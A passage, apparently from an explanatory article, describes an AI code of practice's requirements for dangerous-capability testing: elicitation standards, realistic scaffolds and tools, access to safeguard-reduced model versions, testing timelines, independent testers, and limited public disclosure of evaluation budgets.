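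It also sets two minimum standards. Testers must be able to get as much out of the model as the people who might misuse it, which is close to Redwood Research's idea of a stand-in. They must also give the model a scaffold and tools like those it is likely to have in real use, so testing a bare model isn't enough if the developer plans to sell it as an agent.

Under other parts of the code, testers should get versions of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough engineering help to find bugs and refusals that lower the scores. The code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests. The biology trial took twice that long, plus a year of preparation, so the most informative kind of test doesn't fit this schedule. Developers must also bring in independent testers, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or they search for qualified testers and find none.

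The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has compared eight developers' practices with the elicitation requirement. Its *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists methods including flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and scoring that counts a task as solved if any of five tries succeeds.

The code calls for "adequate" computing budgets but doesn't specify an amount in tokens or dollars. Developers must publish summaries of their safety reports only where this helps to reduce the risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive details. An outsider may therefore learn that a model failed a test of a dangerous capability without learning how much the developer spent trying to make it succeed.
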